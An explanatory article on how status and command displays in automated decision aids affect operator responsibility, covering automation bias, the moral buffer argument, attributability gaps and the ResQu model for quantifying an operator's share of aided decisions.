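# Status displays, command displays and the moral buffer: how interfaces affect operator accountability

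## What status displays and command displays are

Status displays and command displays are two ways of presenting a machine's output to an operator, the person who makes the final decision on how to act. The operator may be a pilot, a clinician, a soldier or an official deciding on a benefit claim. A status display reports or interprets the state of something, such as an aircraft, a patient or a stretch of airspace, without naming an action. A command display names the action the operator should take. Both are aids, meaning automated or AI systems that inform or advise the operator.

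Ice on an aircraft is a useful example because the right response depends on where the ice is. If ice brings the wing close to a stall (a sudden loss of lift), the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane stalls instead, the nose drops without any input from the pilot. To recover, the pilot usually does nearly the opposite, pulling back on the controls, retracting the flaps and, on some aircraft, reducing power. Pilots often cannot see the tail from the cockpit. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice. The researchers sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the pilots who answered may not be typical.

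The project, at the University of Illinois and Ohio State University, aimed to develop an aid that would detect ice from its effect on the aircraft's handling and help the crew deal with it. The researchers considered a status display, which shows where on the aircraft the ice has formed and "leaves the selection of the proper response to the crew", and a command display, which shows the crew which pitch, power and flap settings to use, so they don't have to work out the response themselves. After testing both with pilots in a simulator, Bragg and colleagues suggested command displays for emergencies such as a stall, where speed may be worth the risk of a wrong action, and status displays where the crew has more time or a wrong action would do severe harm.

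*Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992) used these terms before this system existed, treating "command versus status" as levels of support that an aircraft decision aid could give. Cockpit instruments had made the same distinction even earlier. An attitude indicator shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. A flight director, often drawn over the same instrument, adds a pair of bars that the pilot follows to reach the planned path.

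The choice between status and command displays also arises wherever a decision aid advises on whom to treat, whom to detain or what to attack. In these cases, accountability is a concern as well as speed and error. An operator who receives an instruction may feel less responsible for what follows, or may escape blame by citing the machine's instruction.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the scheme that much of the later work uses to classify such displays. The scheme divides what an aid can do into four stages, each matching something a person would otherwise do.

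| Stage | What the aid does | In the icing system | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Senses ice and alerts the crew | Alerts staff to an abnormal pulse |
| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment | Shows where the ice is | Suggests a diagnosis |
| Action selection | Chooses or recommends an action | Recommends a response | Recommends a drug and a dose |
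| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Runs the de-icing equipment | Delivers the dose through a pump |

Status displays support information analysis, while command displays support action selection. Bragg and colleagues made the same distinction in their diagram of a pilot's decision, where the status display supports diagnosis and the command display supports the selection of an action. Other parts of the same system belong to other stages. Deters, Dimock and Selig, in *Icing Encounter Flight Simulator*, describe a strip of light across the instrument panel that draws the pilot's eye to a new problem, and de-icing boots on the wings and tail that the pilot can run by hand or leave to the aid. "Status" and "command" are therefore labels for functions, and one product may contain several of these functions.

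Each stage also has levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale for action selection has ten levels and was published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. As the levels rise, it lists all the options, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one. At higher levels, it carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, then acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it acts alone and ignores the operator. Most command displays are in the middle of this range, offering a short list or a single recommendation.

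A system can have different levels of automation at different stages. A hospital aid may produce the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the doctor may enter a diagnosis and receive an automatic treatment plan. Researchers often combine stage and level into a single degree of automation. Other things equal, an aid has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage or has more authority at the same stage. This ranks aids without measuring how far apart they are, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it doesn't determine whether an aid that diagnoses with full authority and stops there is more or less automated than one that leaves the diagnosis to the doctor but lists a few treatments.

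A command display usually has a higher degree of automation than a status display, because an aid can rarely recommend a response without first diagnosing the problem. However, it does not have to show the diagnosis. In the icing simulator, one group of pilots saw where the ice was and another saw the recommended response, so the command display added an instruction but left out the diagnosis. Designers can also combine the two, but comparing the separate displays does not show how pilots would use the combination.

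Critics doubt how well the scheme, which describes what the machine does, predicts how people behave. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move away from constrained, artificial tasks. The stages are still usable for sorting displays, but a display's place in the table is not by itself evidence of how an operator will respond to it.

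### Borderline cases

Many displays are not clearly status displays or command displays. Asking what would make a display wrong helps to classify it. A report of ice on the tail is true or false regardless of what the pilot wants to do next. Whether an instruction to retract the flaps is good advice depends on the aim and on which risks are considered worth taking, and someone, usually the designer, has decided both in advance.

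A hospital score that estimates a patient's chance of sudden deterioration at 30 per cent is a status. Two doctors could accept the figure and still disagree about moving the patient to intensive care, perhaps because only one of them has a free bed, or because the patient has refused such treatment. If the hospital then adopts a rule that staff must call the emergency team for any score above 20 per cent, the screen stays the same, but a nurse who reads 30 per cent now knows what to do and will have to justify doing anything else. The command is in the hospital's rule, so a reviewer who looked only at the screen would miss it.

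A flag reduces the score to two states, such as a red "high risk" label against some names and nothing against the rest. It is still a status in form, but to set the cut-off the designer had to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and the right balance depends on what staff will do when they see the label. Some flags have only one usual response. A computer's mark on an X-ray prompts the radiologist to look at that spot again, so it works as an instruction about where to look, but the radiologist still decides what the X-ray shows.

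Whether a ranked list works as a status display or a command display depends largely on what it contains. A list of diagnoses ranked by likelihood is information analysis. A list of treatments ranked by expected benefit is action selection at a fairly low level, and a hurried doctor may read the top entry as the recommendation. Lists of cases are harder to classify. A list of benefit claims ranked by suspected fraud looks like an assessment, but if an office can investigate ten claims a week and always starts from the top, the ranking determines which ten claimants it investigates.

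A veto countdown goes further than a command display because the aid announces an action and then performs it when the time runs out. The operator can only choose whether to intervene, and if they are distracted for those few seconds, the action goes ahead by default.

Even a status display can leave the operator with only one thing to do. A pilot who has memorized the recovery for a tailplane stall needs to see only the word "tail" to know the response. Likewise, a pilot who sees an instruction to pull back and retract the flaps can infer that the tail has iced. Where every diagnosis has exactly one approved response, the two displays give a well-trained crew nearly the same information. They still differ in whether the pilot or the system works out the response from the diagnosis. A pilot who does so has a chance to notice that the diagnosis does not fit the way the aircraft is flying,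 but may still miss it.

The simulator that Deters and colleagues built contains a chain of displays that passes from status to command by small steps. The software first calculates the lowest safe airspeed for the iced aircraft:

V_min = √(2W / (ρ · S · C_Lmax))

Here W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C_Lmax the iced wing's maximum lift coefficient. Ice lowers C_Lmax, which raises the minimum airspeed, V_min. The software then uses the current acceleration to project the airspeed ten seconds ahead. If the projected speed is below V_min, it sets a minimum throttle 10 per cent above the present setting. If the aircraft breaks one of the limits, the software recommends a correction, such as pitching down and adding throttle, through the cockpit display and an audible alert. The minimum airspeed is a status and "throttle up" is a command. The minimum throttle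 setting is presented as a limit, but the pilot can comply with it only by pushing the lever forward.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. Operators make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make errors of commission when they follow an aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

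One of Skitka's experiments measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce, and how often they followed its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates performed a simplified flying task: they kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Some had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and map were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and 23 per cent followed all six.

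The students who used the aid relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability. It correctly announced 94 per cent of events, but they put the figure at about 81 per cent. They did better overall than students without the aid, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. But the aid also made commission errors possible, and the figure for these has no comparison group because students without the aid had no directives to follow.

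Both kinds of display can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. An operator who waits for a status display to report a fault will miss any fault it fails to report. A pilot who acts on a status display's false report of wing ice, when the aircraft's behaviour suggests the ice is on the tail, commits an error of commission even though the display gave no instruction. Skitka's aid combined announcements with recommendations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

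Writers on AI often use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition assumes that there is a correct amount of reliance, but a wrong outcome is not enough to show what that amount was. An operator who follows an aid that is right 94 times in 100, and who has no other evidence, will sometimes be wrong without being biased. The errors of Skitka's students count as bias because the students had better evidence in front of them. Operators can also rely on a system too little. Bragg and colleagues warn that pilots who have had bad experiences with a system, or who dislike modern technology, may ignore it when it is right.

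### Four questions about the operator

Suppose the icing aid mistakes tail ice for wing ice and displays an instruction to lower the nose. The pilot complies and the aircraft stalls. People who ask whether the pilot was responsible may be asking any of four questions.

They may be asking whether the decision was good, which depends on the evidence and time available to the pilot. A reasonable decision can still end in a stall. They may want to know whether the pilot felt responsible, which only the pilot can report, though psychologists also have indirect measures. Skitka treated this separately from performance and asked students, in a questionnaire after the task, whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". They may be asking about causal responsibility, or how far the outcome depended on the pilot's contribution. The instruction has no effect on a pilot who would have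 lowered the nose anyway, while a pilot who does whatever the display shows adds no judgement of their own. Finally, they may be asking about accountability, which is whether an airline, a regulator or a court can require the pilot to explain the decision and face blame or sanctions for it.

The quality of an operator's decisions, how responsible the operator feels and whether others hold the operator to account can vary separately. A radiologist who approves every output of an accurate aid makes good decisions and contributes almost nothing to them, yet signs each report and answers for it. A colleague who overrides the aid once, with sound reasons and a bad result, may feel the responsibility keenly and face harder questions from the hospital than someone who had agreed with the machine. A change to a display can also affect only one of the three. Adding a box that the operator must sign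 makes it easier to hold that operator to account, but adds no information to the decision. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. The term mainly concerns felt responsibility, and it bears on the quality of decisions only if people who feel less responsible also decide worse.

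## The argument that an interface can act as a moral buffer

In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined highly autonomous weapons, which need a person only when their goal changes. She made a more general argument in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which covers medicine as well as weapons. If a decision aid can harm people, she argues, its interface may act as a moral buffer, letting users distance themselves morally from their actions, so that they feel less responsible and accountability erodes.

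Cummings gives four reasons why this might happen. The interface can distance users from the people they affect. Users may treat the computer as an agent that acts on its own, or as a legitimate authority. They may also share responsibility with it, as they would with other members of a group.

Cummings starts with automation bias. She cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which an aid gave students six wrong directives. Of the 40 students with the aid, 39 followed at least one, and Cummings concludes that they "almost always" followed wrong directives. That is too strong, since the average student followed about four of the six. Following a directive also does not show how responsible a person feels.

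Cummings relies on Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, for the claim that automation reduces people's sense of accountability. In 1983 Sheridan and two co-authors warned that users may come to believe that the machine controls everything, and so deny that they are accountable when something goes wrong. In 1996 he worried about people "blissfully trusting the technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions". Both are warnings from an experienced engineer, and the second comes from a chapter titled "Speculations on Future Relations Between Humans and Automation". Cummings also cites an experiment in which students who had to justify their performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. This supports the claim that accountability reduces automation bias, but her argument needs the reverse claim.

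### Distance from the people affected

According to Cummings, a key element of a moral buffer is the sense of distance that an interface creates. Her main example is the cruise missile. The US military had recently fired missiles in Iraq from more than 1,000 miles away, and it was developing weapons that an operator could redirect in flight within minutes. Older missiles took months of planning and could not be redirected after launch. Operators of the new weapons would therefore be far from their targets and have much less time to deliberate.

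She adds that a screen can create emotional distance too, because it removes the sights and sounds that would make the victims seem real. Her evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Dave Grossman's work on killing in war. Both concern how people treat victims they cannot see, but neither compared decision aids. Distance also cannot explain a difference between status and command displays, because two operators in the same control room are equally far from the target whether the screen shows "hostile aircraft" or "fire".

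The style of an interface might also matter. Cummings reproduces a screen from a tool for planning missile missions, in which the help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog. She suggests that such a figure could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. She rejects the defence that the dog relieves stress, saying that designers should not reduce stress by making the task seem fun. The dog neither reports a situation nor recommends an action, so any buffering effect it has is unrelated to the choice between status and command displays. Cummings cites no test of whether planners who see the dog choose differently or feel less responsible.

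### The computer as an agent

People often talk about computers as if they had minds. Cummings reports that airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight management systems. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who recorded these questions, linked them to systems that act without human intervention and give the crew little feedback. The pilots were asking about automation that flies the aircraft. With a command display, nothing happens until the operator acts on the recommendation, so the pilots' questions apply to it only by analogy.

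Cummings also cites *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), which describes interviews with 29 male computer science students at a California university. Seventy-nine per cent thought that computers could make decisions, and 45 per cent thought that they could have intentions. The interviewers then described two errors, in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation and another rejected a qualified job applicant. Each story had three versions: the system ran by itself, a low-ranking person such as a hospital orderly operated it, or an expert with authority, such as the attending physician, oversaw it.

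On average, 21 per cent of the students consistently blamed the computer, with no significant difference between the versions. Cummings concludes that educated people with a lot of computer experience hold computers partly responsible for errors, but only a minority of this small group did so. The students' reasons weaken the conclusion further, because many who blamed the computer may have meant only that it was one of the causes. When they blamed the computer, 96 per cent of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80 per cent of their justifications for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. The students were also judging other people's cases, so the interviews did not measure whether someone who uses an aid feels less responsible for the result.

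In a 1997 chapter, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers can diminish people's sense of their own moral agency, leaving them to consider themselves "largely unaccountable for the consequences of their computer use". Cummings adopts this reasoning and adds that operators who see only one part of a large system may not understand the purpose of their own actions. Operators who lose this sense of agency would plausibly blame the computer for errors, but the interviews do not establish that operators lose it.

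### The computer as an authority

Cummings's example of a computer that becomes an authority is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which she describes as a quantitative tool that hospitals use to determine when further treatment would be futile. A doctor deciding whether to withdraw life support might take comfort in thinking that the computer had made the decision.

APACHE's designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings worries that after years of accurate outputs, overworked staff will come to rely on it for hard decisions. The score would become a rule of thumb and then the default. The hospital would then in effect be letting the system decide, although nobody had chosen to give it that power.

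She also notes that doctors generally regard APACHE as a system for predicting outcomes in groups of patients rather than in individuals. Such a prediction is status information. It may show that few patients in a similar condition survive, but it does not settle whether to stop treating a particular patient. Staff habits turn it into a recommendation. If APACHE can become a moral buffer in this way, replacing command displays with status displays would not be enough to prevent moral buffers. Cummings presents this sequence as a possibility, and she does not cite a hospital where it happened or a survey of how staff felt about such decisions.

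### The computer as a member of the group

By 2006, psychologists had good evidence that people often put less effort into a task when they work in a group, an effect known as social loafing. Cummings cites a 1993 review that combined many studies of it. She thinks the computer probably becomes another member of the group, so operators can pass responsibility to it as well as to their colleagues. This would mean that even an operator working alone shares the task with the computer.

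Cummings recommends that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision. This might limit social loafing, but it would not make people less likely to pass responsibility to the computer. She says that researchers understood little about how people working together through computers lose a sense of moral responsibility, and calls for more research.

All four reasons rely on some extrapolation. The experiments on distance and group work involved people dealing with other people. The evidence on agency consisted of pilots' remarks and students' opinions, and the claim about authority assumed that people obey a trusted computer much as they obey a person in charge. Cummings ran no experiment of her own, and she cites none that gave some operators a status display and others a command display and compared how responsible they felt. Such an experiment would have to hold the aid's accuracy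 and the distance from the victim constant and vary only whether the display named an action.

### Moral buffers and moral disengagement

Cummings says a moral buffer is related to, but distinct from, moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argues that people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. Moral disengagement is the process that lets them break those standards without changing them or condemning themselves.

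People can disengage morally from a harmful act by redescribing it, for instance with a euphemism or an appeal to a worthy cause. They can also ignore or play down the harm, or dehumanise or blame the victims. Two further mechanisms are closer to Cummings's subject because they reduce a person's own part in the act. In displacement of responsibility, people see what they do as the decision of an authority. In diffusion of responsibility, they divide the work or the decision among so many people that nobody feels responsible for the whole. Bandura describes a prison guard who took part in 126 executions. His job was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair, and he said, "I wasn't the executioner".

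Moral disengagement happens in a person. A moral buffer is an artefact or process, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that makes disengagement easier. Cummings calls buffers possible "conduits for moral disengagement". Bandura uses moral disengagement to explain how people come to do things they would otherwise condemn, but a buffer can also affect decisions that are right. For example, a doctor who withdraws futile treatment may be doing the right thing, but APACHE would still act as a buffer if it let the doctor avoid thinking of the decision as their own.

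Much of Cummings's argument is already in Bandura's account, which covers obedience, group decisions and weapons guided remotely by computers. Her main addition is the idea that people can shift responsibility to the computer itself. Bandura (2017) applied his theory to drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*. He described officials who shift decisions to people higher in the chain of command, and he wrote that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do.

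This difference matters for displacement because, according to Bandura, people will do things they normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects. Milgram's experimenter did so out loud. A screen that shows "withdraw treatment" cannot accept responsibility. However, Bandura adds that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept it openly either, and tend to signal their approval indirectly. A hospital that tells its doctors to follow an aid may be giving such a signal. The doctors would then be deferring to the hospital, so the same display could act as a buffer in one hospital but not in another with a different policy.

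Bandura says that good functionaries have a strong sense of duty to their superiors but feel no responsibility for the harm they cause. An operator might likewise take great care to follow an aid correctly but feel that the outcome is none of their business. Researchers who measure the effect by asking only "How responsible did you feel?" could therefore confuse a sense of duty to follow the aid with a sense of responsibility for the outcome.

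### Whose values a recommendation reflects

Cummings is mainly concerned with how operators feel. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser raises a different problem, which is whether a decision made with an aid still belongs to the person who made it. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions about responsibility:

- Accountability is about who deserves blame, praise or punishment. It normally requires that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it.
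- Answerability is about who can explain and justify the decision.
- Attributability is about whose decision it was, in the sense of whose values and character it expresses.

He uses "accountability" more narrowly than usual, because he treats having to explain a decision as part of answerability. He separates the questions because they can have different answers. A manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. Someone who relies on an opaque aid may be unable to justify the result, and may deserve blame for that reason.

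Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to offer and many applicants. She wants a diverse workforce but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she reads the applications herself, her choice reflects these values. To save time, she uses an aid that ranks the applicants and recommends the most promising. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or assesses an applicant's commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendations, the result depends partly on values she has never endorsed, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap.

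The gap can exist even when the aid makes no mistake. If the aid favours applicants who have worked very long hours, its information about them could be entirely correct and it could still recommend someone whom Susan would have turned down. Zeiser thinks the decision is fully hers only if she knows which values the aid's recommendations reflect and agrees with them, so it is not enough for those values to match hers by luck.

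Recommendations create this problem because an aid cannot recommend an action without assuming what the action is for, which means are acceptable and how to weigh its drawbacks. Sometimes nobody has stated these assumptions. Zeiser describes a neural network that recommends treatments for breast cancer by predicting what doctors would choose, based on earlier doctors' choices. The data reflect those doctors' value judgements, but a doctor using the system cannot easily find out what they were. Software that shows which details of the patient's record affected the output would help only a little, because it would not explain why those details justify the treatment.

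How much this matters depends on the decision. A pilot who follows an instruction to lower the nose almost certainly endorses the aim of keeping the aircraft in the air. Zeiser accepts that some aims are common sense within a field, such as the recovery of patients in medicine, but points out that people disagree more about side effects and end-of-life care. Attributability gaps should therefore be larger in hiring, or in the decisions for which hospitals might use APACHE, than in a cockpit emergency.

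Zeiser considers three ways to close the gap. Designers can make the aid's values clear enough for users to endorse them, let users adjust the aid to fit their own values, or build an aid that only describes the situation, as a status display does. Such an aid might report that a mole is potentially cancerous and leave the doctor to choose between removing it, watching it and doing nothing.

Zeiser thinks this last approach helps, but that descriptions contain value judgements too. Developers have to decide what to measure, which data to collect and whether the output should meet some standard of fairness. He cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classified faces by gender. The software made more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones, more on women than on men, and the most on darker-skinned women. This was largely due to carelessness about the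 training data, but correcting it would also involve value judgements, because someone has to decide what counts as a representative set of faces. A person's values also show in how they handle evidence, such as how sure they want to be before they act, so a doctor who relies on an aid's classification hands over part of that judgement.

Zeiser accepts the objection that everyone has to depend on facts that other people have gathered. He replies that machine learning involves many choices that developers make by intuition and do not always set out methodically, so users are less likely to discover them. This is a good reason to document such systems better, but it does not show that they are always worse than a colleague's advice, which can be just as hard to examine. Zeiser also says that attributability may be a matter of degree. If so, a status display usually leaves more of the decision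 to the operator, who still has to weigh the options, although the description already reflects some weighing.

None of this depends on how responsible Susan feels. She might feel entirely responsible for a choice that reflects someone else's values, or detached from one that reflects her own.

### Whether feeling less responsible makes someone less responsible

Cummings moves from a diminished sense of responsibility to an erosion of accountability. Whether operators who feel less responsible really are less responsible depends on what moral responsibility requires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it for people who supervise AI systems. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they meet three conditions:

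- They have causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to it.
- They have enough knowledge of the situation, including what they could do and what would follow.
- They have self-control, meaning that they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives a similar list, with freedom to act in place of self-control. Neither list includes feelings. An officer who approves a missile strike with good information, enough time and a real chance to refuse is responsible for it, even if the interface makes it feel like a game. Conversely, a nurse may feel responsible for a death that nobody could have prevented. So feeling less responsible does not by itself show that an operator is less responsible.

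Feeling less responsible can still be a sign that one of the conditions for responsibility is missing. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who could select only one action felt less responsible for a drone crash and rated their knowledge and causal contribution lower. They may have been right about their position. The feeling might also cause a condition to fail, if people who feel less responsible stop checking and so know less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates two effects of distance: it can reduce the sense of responsibility, and it can make it harder to grasp what an action means for others. Only the loss of understanding affects whether the person meets the conditions.

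A command display can weaken the operator's knowledge if it leaves out the diagnosis behind the instruction, but the operator keeps causal power as long as they can refuse. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options, however unattractive, from "pseudo-options" that make no difference. Stopping an entire production line is a real option, even though it is costly. Pressing a stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option, and so is objecting in an organisation that ignores objections by default. An operator who has only a split second to override an output may also have no real power to do so.

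An operator who lacks knowledge may still be to blame for lacking it. We usually excuse people who could not reasonably have known what would happen. But a doctor who stopped reading patients' charts because the score was usually right could have known and chose not to look. The moral buffer explains why such an operator deferred, but it does not excuse them for doing so. Zeiser likewise says that a person who relies on an opaque aid may deserve blame for negligence.

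The definition of moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues use complicates this, because it requires self-control but not good intentions. They connect automation bias with a lack of knowledge. They say that "learned carelessness", in which people stop paying attention because nothing has gone wrong for a long time, could be a failure of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer fit the job. Under their definition, an operator who cannot help losing concentration during a long, dull shift is less responsible, while one who could concentrate but no longer cares is fully responsible. Both might give the same answers on a questionnaire about how responsible they felt.

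Blaming operators for deferring to a computer is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to do otherwise. Patriot missile operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and, as Cummings notes, lacked training in a highly complex system. Deferring is negligent only if the operator ignored contrary evidence, or failed to look for it when there was time and reason to.

Other people may also be responsible, because several people can meet the definition's conditions at once. Blaming a hospital for introducing an aid badly therefore does not automatically excuse the doctor who used it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further for people who set the rules for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They argue that these people must answer for what the agent does even if they were not at fault, because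 they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that adopts a decision aid, since it chooses the aid, the training and the time available long before a doctor sees the screen.

Causal power is also different from causal responsibility. A doctor who could override every recommendation but never does has full causal power but almost no causal responsibility.

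## Calculating the operator's share of a decision

An operator who sometimes overrides an aid contributes to the decisions, but it is hard to say how much. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to calculate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the operator alone. Their main example is an autonomous weapon. Governments had promised to keep a person in control of such weapons, but designers had no agreed way to measure that person's contribution.

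### The formula

The model relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain something is before we learn it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because nobody can do better than guess how it will land. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. If a decision X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is:

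H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once we know Y. Here X is the operator's decision and Y is the aid's advice, so H(X|Y) is how hard the decision is to predict for someone who has seen the advice. Where the aid advises and the operator decides, the operator's share is:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share ranges from 0, when the advice completely determines the decision, to 1, when the decision has no connection with the advice. The general version of the formula replaces X with the action that the whole system carries out, and Y with everything the aid does, including gathering and analyzing data. It therefore also covers systems that can act without the operator.

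Suppose an aid on a warship displays "fire" half the time and "hold" the other half. Whichever it displays, the operator departs from the advice at random in 30 per cent of cases. The operator then fires half the time overall, so H(X) is one bit. Someone who knows the advice still faces a 70 per cent chance that the operator followed it and a 30 per cent chance that they did not:

H(X|Y) = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88

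The operator's share is 0.88 divided by 1, or 0.88. It falls to about 0.29 if the operator departs from the advice in 5 per cent of cases, and to about 0.08 if the operator does so in 1 per cent.

The operator's share measures how hard it is to predict their decisions from the advice, not the percentage of decisions they changed. An operator who departs from the advice three times in ten scores 0.88. The score reaches 1 for an operator who departs from it half the time, then falls as departures become more frequent. An operator who always does the opposite of the advice scores zero, because their decisions can be predicted perfectly from it.

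### What the model predicts

To predict an operator's share in advance, Douer and Meyer add assumptions about how well the operator and the aid can tell targets from other objects. They measure this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), a number from signal detection theory. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on whatever the observer measures. An observer with a d′ of zero can only guess. The model assumes that the operator has evidence that the aid lacks and knows how reliable the aid is. A rational operator will then fire on weaker evidence of their own if the aid has classified the object as a target, and demand stronger evidence if it has not. The better the aid, the more closely the operator's decisions should follow its advice.

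The operator's calculated share falls below 20 per cent once the aid's d′ is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero once the aid's is more than three times as high. If the two are equally good, the share is about 40 to 60 per cent. If they are equally poor, it rises to about 60 to 80 per cent, because the aid's advice is hardly worth using.

The share also depends on whether the operator and the designer agree about the costs of different mistakes. In an example where the aid's d′ is three times the operator's, the share is below 10 per cent if they agree, but between 40 and 50 per cent if they set very different thresholds for firing. An operator who is much more worried than the designer about hitting civilians has good reason to reject some of the aid's targets, however accurate its sensors are. Zeiser's recruiter could not reject her aid's recommendations on this basis,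 because she did not know which values they reflected.

### The laboratory experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory quality-control workers. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. An indicator turned red if the aid classified the item as defective and green if it did not. Students clicked "Accept" or "Reject" and immediately learned whether their choice was right. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

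In the first experiment, 60 students each made 100 decisions with a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with a strong aid, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The researchers made the rectangles harder to tell apart for half of the students, so that their unaided ability matched the weak aid's. The other students could match the strong aid. In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder version with two strong aids. One was the strong aid from the first experiment, and the other flagged items on very little evidence, so it missed almost no defects, but only about half of the items it flagged were defective.

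| Experiment | Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Low | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Low | Strong, but flags too much | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages in these six conditions was 0.98, so the model predicts well which conditions will give operators a larger share. It predicts the size of that share less accurately. The predictions range from 12 to 87 per cent, but the measurements only from 43 to 85. The gap was largest among low-ability students with a strong aid of the ordinary kind, who took on nearly four times the share that the model prescribes.

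This extra contribution made their decisions worse. The strong aid alone had a d′ of 2.3, but the low-ability students who used it achieved only 2.0. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the indicator. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The students' mistake was the opposite of automation bias, because they trusted their own weaker evidence too much. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports the same pattern in 30 more students, who did the harder version while a partner watched. With the strong aid, their measured share was 49 per cent, compared with a predicted 12 per cent.

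The 2019 experiments also measured what Douer and Meyer call subjective responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated how much they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the aid. In the first experiment, the low-ability students' average score for their own contribution was 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one. Across the six conditions, these averages correlated at 0.943 with the measured shares.

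However, all three questions are about reliance. People can know that they relied on an aid and still feel fully responsible for the result, so the correlation mainly shows that students could tell roughly how much they had contributed. Students also rated whether a human who used the aid remained responsible for the classification process. This came closer to measuring felt responsibility, although it was about people in general. In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.9 with the weak aid. With the strong aid, it was 4.3 among low-ability students and 5.0 among the others. Agreement fell as the aid improved but stayed above the middle of the scale. The students were also doing a simple task with instant feedback, which gave them a much better chance to learn how far to trust the aid than a missile crew would have.

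### What a score near zero means

Suppose two radiologists each approve 1,000 reports from an aid. One examines every scan and agrees with the aid every time, while the other never looks at a scan. Both have a share of zero, because the aid's output predicts all of their decisions. The careful radiologist would probably have caught a mistake if there had been one, but the share depends only on the decisions they made.

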